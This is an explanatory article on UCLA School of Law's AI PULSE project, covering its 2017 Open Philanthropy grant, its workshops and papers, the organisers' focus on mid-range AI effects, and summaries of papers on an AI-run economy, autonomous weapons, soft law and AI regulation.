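# The AI PULSE workshops at UCLA School of Law

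## What was AI PULSE, and which meetings did it hold?

AI PULSE was a project at UCLA School of Law that studied how artificial intelligence might change society and how law might govern it. It began in 2017 with a gift of about $1.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaking organisation, and its last paper dates from March 2020. The organisers brought together legal scholars, social scientists, philosophers and AI researchers at a few meetings. Nearly everything the project published came from two of these, the workshop "AI in Strategic Context" in May 2018 and the Summer Institute on AI and Society in Edmonton, Canada, in July 2019. The organisers concentrated on what they called the middle range, meaning effects of AI larger than those of the products then on sale but short of a self-directed superintelligence.

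The project took its name from its parent, the Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE), which dates from 2009. According to its web page, UCLA Law's *The Science of Solid Policy*, PULSE studies how facts discovered through science and credited as evidence influence law and policy. The page's examples are forensic science, psychological research on implicit bias, and disputes over climate change. PULSE took up AI later, through a more general interest in the future.

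In 2016 PULSE held a symposium on technology and the law in 2030. Jennifer Mnookin, the law school's dean, and Richard Re, an assistant professor who directed PULSE with her, asked each participant to choose a scientific or technological development that might revolutionise their field within about fifteen years. *Imagining the Legal Landscape* (Mnookin and Re, 2016) introduces the resulting essays, which went well beyond AI. Elizabeth Joh wrote about robot police, Robin Feldman about gene editing and the patent system, Erin Murphy about the collection of DNA for criminal justice, and Re about an imaginary device for total surveillance. Chris Kelty discussed AI as one of the pressures that might break copyright and trademark law. The editors were mildly surprised that no essay was wholly dystopian and that none imagined civilisation ending by 2030.

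One contributor was Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, whose essay offered a framework for managing dangerous technologies and used do-it-yourself kits for designing microbes as one of its cases. Within a year he was leading AI PULSE with Re. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019), the introduction to the project's first papers, cited the essay in discussing a problem of timing: early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to control them, and by the time the effects are clear, too many people have a stake in its growth.

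### The gift and the people

Open Philanthropy's grant page, *UCLA School of Law*, lists an award of $1,536,222 in May 2017. Parson and Re planned to use it for two three-year fellowships, whose holders would carry out research, write papers and organise events. If the whole grant was spent over those three years, it came to a little over half a million dollars a year. Helen Toner investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, which filed it under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

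The law school described the same funding slightly differently. *Women in Leadership* (2017), the autumn issue of UCLA Law's magazine, describes the subject as "disruptive societal and legal changes" from AI and includes "exercises" in the plan, along with workshops and publications. It also describes AI safety as a rapidly advancing field with legal and policy dimensions for PULSE to explore. So from the start, the funder's focus on advanced AI overlapped considerably with the law school's focus on law and social disruption, but was not identical to it.

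Neither leader was a computer scientist. Parson had spent his career mainly on environment and energy policy. In an interview with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute* (2019), he said that some scientific and technical training had given him a lasting interest in how societies get the benefits of a technology and limit its harms, which led him to AI. He also called AI PULSE an outgrowth of the law school's older work on science, technology and law, which fits the 2016 symposium.

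Alicia Solow-Niederman was a fellow from 2017, the year she finished at Harvard Law School, to 2019. As a fellow, she taught a seminar on disruptive technology and wrote an article with Re on AI in the justice system. Elana Zeide was the other fellow. Parson and colleagues give her that title in early 2019, but the dates of her appointment are less clear.

### Four meetings

Organisers' introductions and sets of papers document the two large meetings. *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, 2019) introduced the set from Edmonton. The record of each of the two small meetings is a single entry in the CV of Solow-Niederman, who spoke at both.

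| Date | Meeting | Place | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Working meeting on "explainability" | UCLA School of Law | CV of Solow-Niederman only, with no host named |
| May 2018 | "AI in Strategic Context" | Venue not given | Introduction by Parson and colleagues, and seven papers |
| March 2019 | PULSE workshop on AI and law enforcement | UCLA School of Law | CV of Solow-Niederman only |
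| 21–24 July 2019 | Summer Institute on AI and Society | Amii, Edmonton | Introduction by Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, and eight workgroup papers |

There is no sign of a workshop in 2017. The magazine article from that autumn refers to PULSE's workshops as future events, and Solow-Niederman's CV lists nothing from UCLA before February 2018, though the CV is weak evidence because it includes only a selection of her talks. Still, a late start would be unsurprising, since the award arrived in May 2017 and the first fellow graduated that year.

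The February 2018 meeting dealt with explainability, or whether people can find out why an AI system produced the result it did. Solow-Niederman spoke on "The Right to Explanation & the GDPR", the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect three months later. Lawyers were then arguing over whether it entitled people to the reasons behind automated decisions about them. Her CV lists the event as a "UCLA Working Meeting" at the law school and does not mention PULSE. PULSE was probably involved, since she was its fellow in AI at the time and the meeting was held at the law school. The topic mattered to the project, and Parson and colleagues later gave the opacity of many prominent algorithms as one of three reasons to expect AI to be harder to govern than other contested technologies.

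"AI in Strategic Context" followed in May 2018. Speakers presented preliminary versions of papers, the group discussed them, and the authors then rewrote them for readers outside their own disciplines. In the spirit of the 2016 symposium, the organisers encouraged the authors to speculate somewhat more than they would for scholarly peers. UCLA Law (2019) named PULSE as the convener. Parson and colleagues wrote that their collection "includes seven of the resultant papers", so some talks may never have been published. Neither account includes a venue or an attendance list, so the only participants who can be named with confidence are the organisers and those whose papers were published, though there may well have been others.

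The March 2019 workshop on AI and law enforcement has PULSE in its title, so PULSE was clearly the host. Solow-Niederman presented "The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment" with Guy Van den Broeck, a UCLA computer scientist. In criminal justice, algorithmic risk assessment means using software to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, to inform decisions by judges and other officials. Solow-Niederman presented the work again at the We Robot conference in Miami in April, and the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* published it that year with YooJung Choi as a third author. No other speakers are known from this workshop or from the explainability meeting.

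The Summer Institute in July 2019 was much bigger. AI PULSE and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, co-sponsored it. Parson organised it with Alona Fyshe, of the University of Alberta and Amii, and Dan Lizotte, of the University of Western Ontario. Eighty researchers, professionals and advanced students attended, and eight workgroups of participants each published a short provisional paper.

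### Eighteen papers

The published record is small enough to count by hand. eScholarship, the University of California's open-access repository, holds 18 items in the series "AI PULSE Papers", and they fall into three groups:

- eight from the 2018 workshop, which the repository dates to 8 March 2019 (an introduction and seven papers);
- nine from the Summer Institute, dated 26 September 2019 (an introduction and eight workgroup papers);
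- one later paper by Parson alone, dated 16 March 2020, a thought experiment about whether an AI could run an economy better than markets do.

When UCLA Law announced the AI PULSE website on 12 March 2019, it referred to "eight pieces" from the 2018 workshop, counting the introduction to the collection as one of them. The introduction refers to seven papers. Its cover sheet is dated 8 February 2019, a month before the date in the repository's listing.

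A dozen people wrote the eight pieces from 2018, and about fifty wrote the nine from Edmonton. Five people are in both groups: Parson, Zeide (whom the repository lists the second time as "Elana Seide"), Robert Lempert, Gary Marchant and Osonde Osoba. Re and Solow-Niederman, who helped write the first introduction, are not in the second group.

The website's launch announcement also invited outside authors to get in touch about publishing there, but every item in the repository's series comes from one of the two large meetings or from Parson himself. AI PULSE therefore looks more like a publisher of its own proceedings than the open platform the law school advertised.

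The repository's usage table, eScholarship's *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)*, records 1,378 requests for the series from January to April 2025, five years after the last paper appeared. Marchant's paper on soft law (standards, codes and certification schemes that set expectations without direct enforcement by governments) received 557 of them, about 40 per cent. "AI & Agency", from the Summer Institute, was second with 153, and Lempert's essay on two possible futures with AI was last with 9.

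Marchant's paper distorts any comparison between the meetings. The 2018 collection leads the Edmonton one by 797 requests to 525, but without Marchant's paper, its other seven pieces average about 34 requests each, against 58 for the nine from Edmonton. These figures support only cautious conclusions, because the repository calls them approximate, a request doesn't mean that someone read the paper, and the count leaves out anyone who went to the project's own website. Still, the difference between one paper with a steady audience and the others, which get a few visits a week or fewer, is too large to be an accident of counting.

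### After March 2020

Parson and colleagues called the 2018 papers the first output of what they hoped would be a continuing inquiry, and they promised more workshops. They kept that promise with the Summer Institute. The series of papers stops after Parson's paper of March 2020, and the eScholarship listing had nothing newer in June 2026.

It is unclear whether AI PULSE formally closed, and nobody seems to have announced an end to it. In August 2026, the UCLA Law page for PULSE still listed Zeide as the programme's AI fellow and carried the text announcing the 2017 grant, with no newer AI work. An undated episode page for the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You* lists Parson as the project's director. Neither page is much evidence that the project was still active, since web pages can go unrevised for years.

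The law school's work on AI moved to the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, which UCLA founded in 2020 as a joint venture of its law and engineering schools. The institute hosted Solow-Niederman for a podcast on holding algorithms accountable in April 2020 and a webinar on AI standards in May 2023. The law school's long 2026 account of its AI activities, *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*, centres on the institute and does not mention PULSE. AI PULSE most likely wound down when its funding ran out, since three years of fellowships from 2017 would have ended in about 2020, the year of the last paper.

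## Why did the organisers look between present harms and existential risk?

The organisers thought that most research on AI's social effects dealt with either immediate harms or existential risk, and that people trained in law and policy could do useful work on the problems in between. In their introduction to the 2018 workshop papers, Parson and colleagues sorted existing research by how soon the researchers expected trouble. Most scholars studied products that were on the market or close to it. They asked who should pay when a self-driving car causes harm, whether algorithms used in hiring or criminal justice are biased, how to protect privacy when companies combine large data sets, and whether people can get an explanation of an automated decision. A smaller number studied existential risk from superintelligence, arguing that a catastrophe of that size deserves attention even if it is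 distant or unlikely. Existential risk got so much press coverage that researchers on bias and privacy at first struggled to get as much notice.

Parson and colleagues thought the middle ground between present harms and existential risk got too little attention overall, though some of its problems had received attention. They pointed to job losses, social scoring and autonomous weapons as problems that were already present and could grow much larger. They chose the middle ground because it suited their experience with energy, the environment, internet governance and cybersecurity, and because they were less likely to repeat what others had done. They added that present harms and existential risk also mattered.

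In the abstract of a research-paper version from the same year, Parson and colleagues made a stronger claim, that mid-term effects "may be of greatest importance" given their likelihood, their size and the chance of influencing them early. The introduction has no estimate of any of these, so the claim is best read as a hunch. Neglect alone is a weak reason to study something, so the case for the middle range depends on whether it contains problems that governments could do something about.

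### Why AI is hard to govern

The organisers drew on the dilemma of control, the problem that a technology's effects tend to become clear only once it is hard to restrain. Parson's 2016 essay had discussed this problem of timing, and the organisers credited the idea to David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology*. Parson and colleagues called the tension real but not absolute. They added that a technology's effects depend on who develops it and how people use it, so nobody can work them out by examining the technology alone.

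The organisers expected AI to be a harder case than most, for three reasons. It has no firm definition, so it is difficult to specify what a regulator should regulate. It is also foundational, like electricity and the steam engine. Progress in AI can speed up research in other fields, so its effects appear in areas a regulator might not be watching. Finally, many of the leading systems are opaque even to experts, and two prominent researchers had recently compared the field to alchemy.

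### Where the middle range begins and ends

The lower boundary is a matter of scale. AI products in 2019 mostly fitted into decisions that some person or organisation already made, for example by advising a doctor or replacing a driver. Parson and colleagues thought this was simply because such products were the easiest to sell. They proposed three ways in which AI could go further. It could do roughly what a present actor does, but on a scale that takes power from the people who now decide or changes what they are trying to achieve. It could take over work that no single actor does, such as setting prices, which in a market result from a vast number of separate choices. Or it could do something that nobody does at present, though they had no example of this.

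Human control sets the upper boundary of the middle range. Within it, AI does not direct itself, and people still largely decide how to develop and use it. The boundary depends on AI's independence rather than its ability, so an enormously capable system that did what its owners wanted would still fall within the range. Parson and colleagues admitted that the extent of human control might be ambiguous in practice.

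They gave five examples of what might lie between the boundaries:

- AI could manage economic activity on a larger scale than any present company does.
- It could advise or partly replace legislatures, officials, courts and even elections.
- It could upset competition between companies and other institutions, with large shifts in power.
- It could make influence over people much more effective, whether the aim was healthier living, a new religion or political obedience.
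- It could undermine beliefs about human beings on which democracy and markets rest, for instance through convincing fake video.

The organisers expected the early effects of such changes to be largely good, because people buy products that they want. This reason applies less as AI moves into government and other settings where nobody is choosing to buy it.

Researchers on present harms can examine a record, and researchers on superintelligence can stipulate what the machine is like and reason from there. Parson and colleagues noted in the abstract that neither approach is possible for the middle range. Their answer was to study the people and organisations whose decisions shape AI: what they want, what they can do, what they know, and how their choices depend on one another's.

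The introduction sketches what this would involve. The richest technology companies can afford research with no product in sight, and they may have to let scarce top researchers pursue their own ambitions. Chinese companies may mix commercial aims with those of the state. A model that treats AI developers as ordinary profit-seeking firms would miss all of this. The introduction lists these motives but does not work out how the actors would respond to one another.

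### "Max", an AI that runs the economy

*Max* (Parson 2020), a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, is the fullest treatment of any of the five examples. Parson first posted it in December 2019. The cover sheet of the AI PULSE version is dated 11 February 2020, about a month before the date in the repository's listing. In his note, Parson thanks participants in the workshop held at UCLA on 21 May 2018 for comments on an earlier version, so the paper probably began there.

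"Max" reopens an argument from the 1920s about whether socialist planning could work. A planner has to know what people want, what else each input could produce, and what everything costs. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could get this information only from the prices that emerge when people trade. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, much as markets do. Hayek answered that this was hopeless in practice because there was too much to know and it changed too quickly. Parson illustrates this with the half-price sale of day-old muffins. In a last reply, published in 1967 after his death, Lange wrote that computers had made the problem easy.

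Parson thought that neither side could win, because each relied on a guess about future machines. He thought better AI, far more data, and the growth of companies such as Amazon that already plan huge operations by algorithm were reasons to revisit the debate. So he granted Max unlimited computing power, but not unlimited data, and asked what difficulties would remain. He also assumed that goods are still scarce, consumers choose for themselves, some people still work, and firms still exist. He then compared three designs.

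"Quantity Max" tells each firm what it will receive and what it must produce, as a Soviet planner did. Parson rejected this design because managers would have information that Max lacked, and could cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers. More computing power would not help, because the problem is the managers' incentives.

"Price Max" sets every price and leaves firms to organise themselves. Managers who can keep some of the profit have a reason to run their firms well. But Max needs a great deal of data to reconstruct the prices that a market would have produced anyway.

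"Pigovian Max", Parson's favourite, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adds a tax or subsidy. The name comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who is associated with taxes on activities that harm third parties. In the simplest case,

final price = agreed price + cost to others − benefit to others.

If a litre of fuel sells for $1.00 and does 30 cents' worth of damage to everyone else, the buyer pays $1.30. Max would also take away the excess profits that firms earn from market power, which would remove most of their reason to seek that power.

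The design becomes more powerful, and more alarming, if Max adjusts each sale separately. Max could then charge poor buyers less, and could raise tax revenue without discouraging any trade, by taking only part of the gain from sales that would happen anyway. But it could also penalise people for having an unpopular religion or being grumpy, and Parson thought this could quickly lead to tyranny.

Max also needs a goal. Parson suggested that a legislature or a jury of citizens could approximate one by setting four numbers: how much to dislike inequality, how much weight to give the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh material consumption against things like a healthy environment. The system is meant to stop people from profiting through rigged markets, but anyone who could quietly manipulate those settings, or the many technical steps between them and actual prices, would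 have extraordinary power.

He concluded that Max was plausible but not necessarily likely, and that it could turn out well or badly depending on the details. What began as extreme speculation came to look almost like a reform of capitalism. He worried most that private companies were already building, for their own purposes, much of what Max would require, and that their power could be self-reinforcing. He therefore called for large public investment in AI designed for broad public benefit.

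Parson's finding of plausibility is weaker than it sounds, because he assumed unlimited computing and so set aside the computing problem that had divided Hayek and Lange. He did show that some forms of planning would fail even with perfect computers. The call for public investment doesn't rely on the assumption of unlimited computing.

Defenders of free markets have objected to the whole enterprise. An essay from Human Progress argues that such plans ignore how property, prices and profit generate information. The Montreal Economic Institute, a think tank that also cites "Max", adds that much of what will matter tomorrow has not yet been imagined. These objections are strong against Price Max but weaker against Pigovian Max, which lets traders set the first price. Parson conceded, however, that people who expect an adjustment may bargain less hard or try to game it, which would make the prices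 Max starts from less informative.

### A period, a size or a mechanism?

The phrase "middle range" suggests a period of time, and Parson and colleagues loosely described it as some combination of time-scale and intensity. Others were already debating whether to divide AI's problems this way. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had been trying to reconcile the camps focused on near-term and long-term AI. Baum (2016) argued that some actions would reduce both short-term and long-term threats. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they unite around their shared interest in AI.

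Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, described the introductions to the two AI PULSE collections as the only publications he knew of that singled out medium-term AI for attention. He built on the organisers' definition, and Parson and Re commented on his draft. Baum listed six things that "medium-term" could refer to: dates, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. He classed the AI PULSE definition as mainly about impact and thought it reasonable, but he had two quibbles. AI was arguably already operating on a large scale, which blurs the definition's lower boundary, and a superintelligent AI might stay under human control, which blurs the upper one.

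Baum hoped that the medium term might be soon enough to interest presentists and consequential enough to interest futurists, but it might also be a "dead zone" that interested neither. He found the best support for his hope in governance, since institutions founded now may last for decades. The evidence was ambiguous on whether competing AI projects would cooperate.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the division itself. They argued that people who say "near-term" or "long-term" conflate how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree and can vary independently. For example, an algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations, but a researcher who classes it as "near-term" may never ask about that.

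The criticism applies to the organisers too. Prunkl and Whittlestone sorted published definitions by type, placing one AI PULSE cluster, present applications, under the timing of effects and the other, existential risk, under extremity. If the clusters belong to different scales, they are not two ends of one scale with a gap between them. Even so, Prunkl and Whittlestone praised Parson and colleagues for stating their focus and reasons openly. They also cited the introduction when explaining why their own work dealt with the medium- and long-term effects of fairly ordinary AI.

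The middle range makes most sense as a kind of mechanism rather than a period of time, since neither of its boundaries includes a date. The lower boundary depends on whether AI has changed who makes a decision, or turned something that nobody decided into a decision, and the upper one depends on whether people are still in charge. Max fits this reading well, since Parson never says when it might arrive and leaves open whether it would do good or harm.

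### Is the gap still there?

The gap between research on present harms and research on existential risk is now much smaller. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines the economy, culture and the state, which covers most of the organisers' five examples. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, governments and companies have less reason to look after anyone. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue. Remedies may only move the problem, since people who have lost their wages and live on state support would depend on a state that no longer needs them.

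Others have since treated slow loss of control as a standard topic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists it as a separate category and describes it as an unintended result of many AI systems acting across society. Yet Kulveit and colleagues complained in 2025 that most work on existential risk concerned deliberate misuse or a sudden takeover.

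The organisers' attention to actors may be the part of their programme that others have taken up least. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements against AI. Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance, arguing that competition removes those who resist and that economic power can buy political support. But whether resistance would fail depends on who resists and what they can do, which is what Parson and colleagues had wanted to study.

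*Gradual Disempowerment* also challenges the boundary between the middle range and existential risk. The organisers placed existential risk beyond the middle range, in cases where AI escapes human direction. Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to permanent human disempowerment in which each AI system may do just what its owner asked. Mechanisms from the middle range could therefore lead to an existential catastrophe.

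AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the boundary less clear in another way. They typically choose their own steps towards a goal that a person has set, so they are partly self-directed even though people built and deployed them and can usually switch them off. By the organisers' definition, most probably still belong in the middle range. Parson had allowed for some of this in a footnote to "Max", where he wrote that AI would be under control only as much as anything in so complex a system can be. Agents are harder to classify when a company could take back a decision from them but would lose too much business by doing so.

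## What did the papers from the 2018 workshop argue?

The seven papers deal with weapons, regulation, trade secrets, political theory and the future of the company. All are concerned with decision-makers, as Parson and colleagues had recommended. They began as workshop drafts, which the authors revised for readers in other fields.

The papers had eight authors. Ciara Sterbenz and Robert Trager were political scientists at UCLA, Gary Marchant and Natalie Ram were legal scholars, Andrew Grotto worked on technology policy, and Davide Panagia was a political theorist. Robert Lempert and Osonde Osoba came from RAND, an American research institute.

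### Cheap weapons and credible threats

A state has reason to doubt an opponent's threat of war, because even an opponent with no intention of fighting can gain by bluffing if the state would give in. Scholars of war often argue that a threat becomes credible when making it requires a greater sacrifice than a bluffer would accept. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) asks what happens to this idea when autonomous weapons let states fight with little sacrifice.

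They started from a simple condition. A state is willing to fight if

p × v − c > 0,

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value it places on whatever is in dispute, and c is its cost of war. Its opponent does the same sum with 1 − p and its own value and cost. Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of winning something worth 50 to it. If war would cost 60, the state stays out, because 45 − 60 is negative. If new weapons cut the cost to 10, it becomes willing to fight over the same thing.

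A state can show in two ways that it is willing to fight. It can commit resources up front, for example by mobilising an army, or it can make backing down damaging, as when a leader makes a public threat that voters will remember. A tripwire force, a small group of soldiers stationed near the opponent, does both. The soldiers are too weak to win a battle, but their deaths would push their country into the war.

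Sterbenz and Trager concluded that autonomous weapons matter most when a powerful state threatens a state that cannot do it much damage. The powerful state would lose very little in a war, and its opponent knows this, so moving the weapons to the border is enough to make the threat believable. A tripwire force would seem far too expensive for this purpose.

But the powerful state also loses some ways of showing that it is serious. Diplomacy often persuades because it is risky, since a harsh demand might lead the other side to find allies or strike first. A state with little to fear from either can't prove its resolve this way. Sterbenz and Trager called this "Goliath's Curse", borrowing the term from earlier work. They expected such states to rely more on their reputation for following through. That could make war more likely, because both sides find it hard to back down once they have staked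 their reputations. Powerful states might also start disputes that they would once have let go, like the one worth 50 in the example.

Sterbenz and Trager expected much less to change between states that can badly hurt each other. Autonomous weapons make it cheaper to send force abroad, but they do not stop missiles from landing at home. Moving cheap machines towards a nuclear power would show almost nothing about a state's willingness to fight it, so stationing soldiers as a tripwire would still be useful. Risking soldiers might even become a stronger signal as it became rarer. Sterbenz and Trager saw speed as the main new danger between equals, because fast weapons could make a first strike more attractive or interact in ways nobody planned, as trading algorithms did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They added that machines do not panic and might prevent some wars.

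The logic is clear, but the evidence for it is thin. Sterbenz and Trager noted that the United States lost 10 per cent of its aerial personnel in Vietnam but no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. People flew those drones by remote control, mostly over places with weak air defences, so the comparison is better evidence about remote warfare than about autonomy. Autonomous weapons are also fairly old. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have used them since the early 1980s, including ship-mounted guns that can operate by algorithm. This does little to weaken the model, which depends on weapons being cheap, whether a person or an algorithm aims them.

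A bigger difficulty is that weaker states can also get cheap weapons. For the case where one side is stronger, Sterbenz and Trager assumed that only that side had the new technology and that the weaker side could not strike back at the stronger side's society. Ukraine has since used inexpensive drones to hit targets deep inside Russia. By Sterbenz and Trager's reasoning, a weaker state that can do this makes the relationship more equal, and the stronger state again needs costly signals to be believed.

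Their prediction that powerful states would take up more small disputes is hard to test. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes a surge in American military adventurism in 2026 and fading interest among the major military powers in limits on autonomous weapons. This fits the prediction, but Hiebert blames an aggressive mindset in the Pentagon for both the adventurism and the desire for new weapons, whereas in the model the adventurism follows from cheaper weapons.

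The worry about speed has held up better. Sterbenz and Trager took the flash-crash comparison from an article by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre was still asking whether machines could start a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control. He also thought that people would probably have to suffer and die for wars to end, however many machines took part. If he is right, human losses will remain as important in conflicts between equals as Sterbenz and Trager argued. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) discusses one such conflict, the rivalry between the United States and China.

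### Soft law and hard law

In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) thought governments were unlikely to regulate AI soon in the way they regulate food, drugs, aircraft and cars, as Elon Musk had urged on Twitter in November 2017. AI cuts across industries and government agencies, and some of the worries about it, such as unemployment and biased algorithms, are not the responsibility of any existing regulator. It also changes faster than agencies can write rules, which Marchant called the pacing problem, and governments fear that strict rules would help their foreign competitors. He expected piecemeal regulation at best over the next few years, and no comprehensive regulation "for some time" unless a disaster provoked a drastic and badly designed response.

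In the meantime, governance would have to rely mostly on soft law. Organisations can adopt and revise a voluntary code quickly, try several at once, and apply them across borders. Marchant acknowledged that only responsible companies comply, that some companies use a code to look as if they are dealing with a problem, and that the wording is often too vague for anyone to check compliance. South Korea's government began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007 but had never posted a final version online.

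Marchant responded to the lack of enforcement by identifying others who could press companies and researchers to comply. Insurers could refuse to cover a company that ignored a recognised standard, and journals and funders could make similar demands of researchers. If a company publicly promised to follow a code and then broke it, the US Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as a deceptive business practice. A court could also treat a company's failure to meet a voluntary standard as evidence of negligence. These suggestions are the most practical part of the paper, though each depends on a code specific enough for someone to tell when a company has broken it.

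The number of codes was also a problem. Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee, which would track the codes and standards, point out gaps and contradictions, score programmes against their stated goals, and bring people together to settle unsolved problems. Marchant compared it to the conductor of an orchestra. He left open who would fund and staff it and how it would keep everyone's trust.

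Marchant's forecast was too pessimistic about Europe. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, little more than two years after he wrote, and it entered into force in August 2024. *Adaptive Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture and Food Systems* describes it as the most comprehensive risk-based framework for AI now in force. "For some time" could cover the five and a half years between his paper and the Act's entry into force, but Europe passed the law without a disaster to prompt it. But he also wrote that soft law sometimes becomes regulation once people have tried it out, and this is roughly what happened. In 2018 the Commission had chosen voluntary guidelines while promising to review the law if necessary.

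In the United States, he has been right about the federal government. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and *Adaptive Governance* describes an American mixture of agency guidance, technical standards and rules for particular sectors. The states have done more. California, for instance, passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The industry has long wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which suggests that those laws have an effect. *AI's economic reckoning*, a 2026 briefing on technology policy, describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn and others had hoped to attach a narrow override to online safety legislation.

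Europe's experience also partly supports Marchant's doubts about fixed rules. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving AI systems, including serious harm to property. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concludes that this duty would not apply. "Property" in these rules seems to mean physical objects, and nothing physical was damaged. A regulator could revise guidance on this point fairly quickly, but amending the Act would take much longer.

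Soft law has spread. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* cites an inventory that listed more than 150 frameworks and guidelines by June 2020. But soft law has not always been quick. Marchant described fourteen AI ethics standards that the engineers' association IEEE planned to finish by the end of 2021. The one on algorithmic bias is dated 2024, the year the AI Act became law.

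The number of codes is little indication of whether anyone follows them. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant presented a database of soft law and hoped that its first findings would suggest ways to make such programmes more effective and credible, so Marchant evidently did not think his earlier suggestions were enough. He still supported soft law, and in a later essay, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he adapted Winston Churchill's remark about democracy to call it possibly the worst form of governance except for all the others.

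The coordinating committee has made less progress. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does part of the committee's intended work by collecting AI policies in an online observatory, but no institution seems to do all of it. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* describes three expert workshops in 2023 as first steps towards identifying specific tasks for international governance. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a public-private body with a board of technical experts. His proposal goes further than Marchant's because this body would regulate AI rather than only coordinate other people's efforts.

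### Why Europe and America differ

Grotto (2019), in *Genetically Modified Organisms*, opened with a description of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) that would also suit AI. The technology promised to lengthen lives and reduce poverty. American public money and mostly American companies had developed it, and most scientists thought its products safe, but some commentators warned of planetary catastrophe.

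The comparison is useful because the United States and the European Union had much the same scientific evidence but adopted different policies, so the science alone cannot explain the difference. Grotto drew lessons from the contrast for governing AI, the most obvious being that developers cannot count on expert assurances of safety to win over the public.

Later research on GMOs supports this reading. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2026), in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*, attribute the split to differences in public attitudes and policy priorities. Broadly, American regulators focused on the finished product and European regulators on the process of genetic modification. The industry had a lot at stake. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* reports 75.4 million hectares of genetically modified crops in the United States and 67.9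 million in Brazil, while European farmers grow very few.

Osoba thought such differences would last. According to the abstract in eScholarship's *Recent uclalaw_pulse items* (2026), his paper, "Technocultural Pluralism", extended the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that conflicts after the Cold War would come from culture more than from politics or economics. Osoba applied this to "technocultures", meaning linked systems of technology and culture. He expected regions with different technocultures to want different things from AI, and their regulators to keep interfering with one another.

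So far AI has followed the pattern of GMOs, with a broad law in Europe and a patchwork of laws in the United States. But Kenneally and O'Farrell find that the two systems for regulating GMOs have grown more alike over time, and they discuss a February 2024 European vote to loosen the rules. The vote came almost thirty years after the crops reached the American market, so Osoba could fairly reply that the friction had lasted long enough to matter. Osoba's regions may also be too large, since views on AI regulation differ sharply within the United States, for example between California and the industry's allies in Congress.

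GMOs are an imperfect guide to AI. In a report on historical models for AI governance, RAND found no perfect analogue among past technologies and noted that governing physical assets differs from governing non-physical ones. Customs officers can stop a shipment of seed more easily than a model that anyone can download.

### Small samples and political machines

Ram (2019), in *One Shot Learning in AI Innovation*, considered one-shot learning, which means learning from a single example or very few, much as a child who has seen one picture of a giraffe can recognise the next. In 2018, designers of algorithms mostly promised better predictions from more data. Ram argued that wider use of one-shot learning might make AI more biased and more opaque, and she saw trade secrecy as central to both harms.

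One unusual example has little effect on what a system learns from a million examples, but it may determine the result when there are only three. If the developer treats the examples as a trade secret, a defendant or patient whom the system has misjudged may never find out that the examples were unusual.

Learning from a few examples is now common, but the way it works complicates Ram's concern. A user can put two or three examples in a prompt, and a language model will usually pick up the pattern. This works because the developer has already trained the model on an enormous amount of text, so the technique has not replaced large data sets. The user can see the examples in the prompt, but anyone affected by the resulting decision usually cannot. Much of the secrecy now concerns the original training data and the model itself.

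The dispute over secrecy now also involves national security. Villasenor (2025), a UCLA professor, testified to a congressional subcommittee about trade secrets in AI and discussed both economic espionage and transparency. A developer that wants to keep its methods private can cite the risk of foreign theft as well as commercial competition, which makes it harder to get the disclosure that Ram's argument seems to call for.

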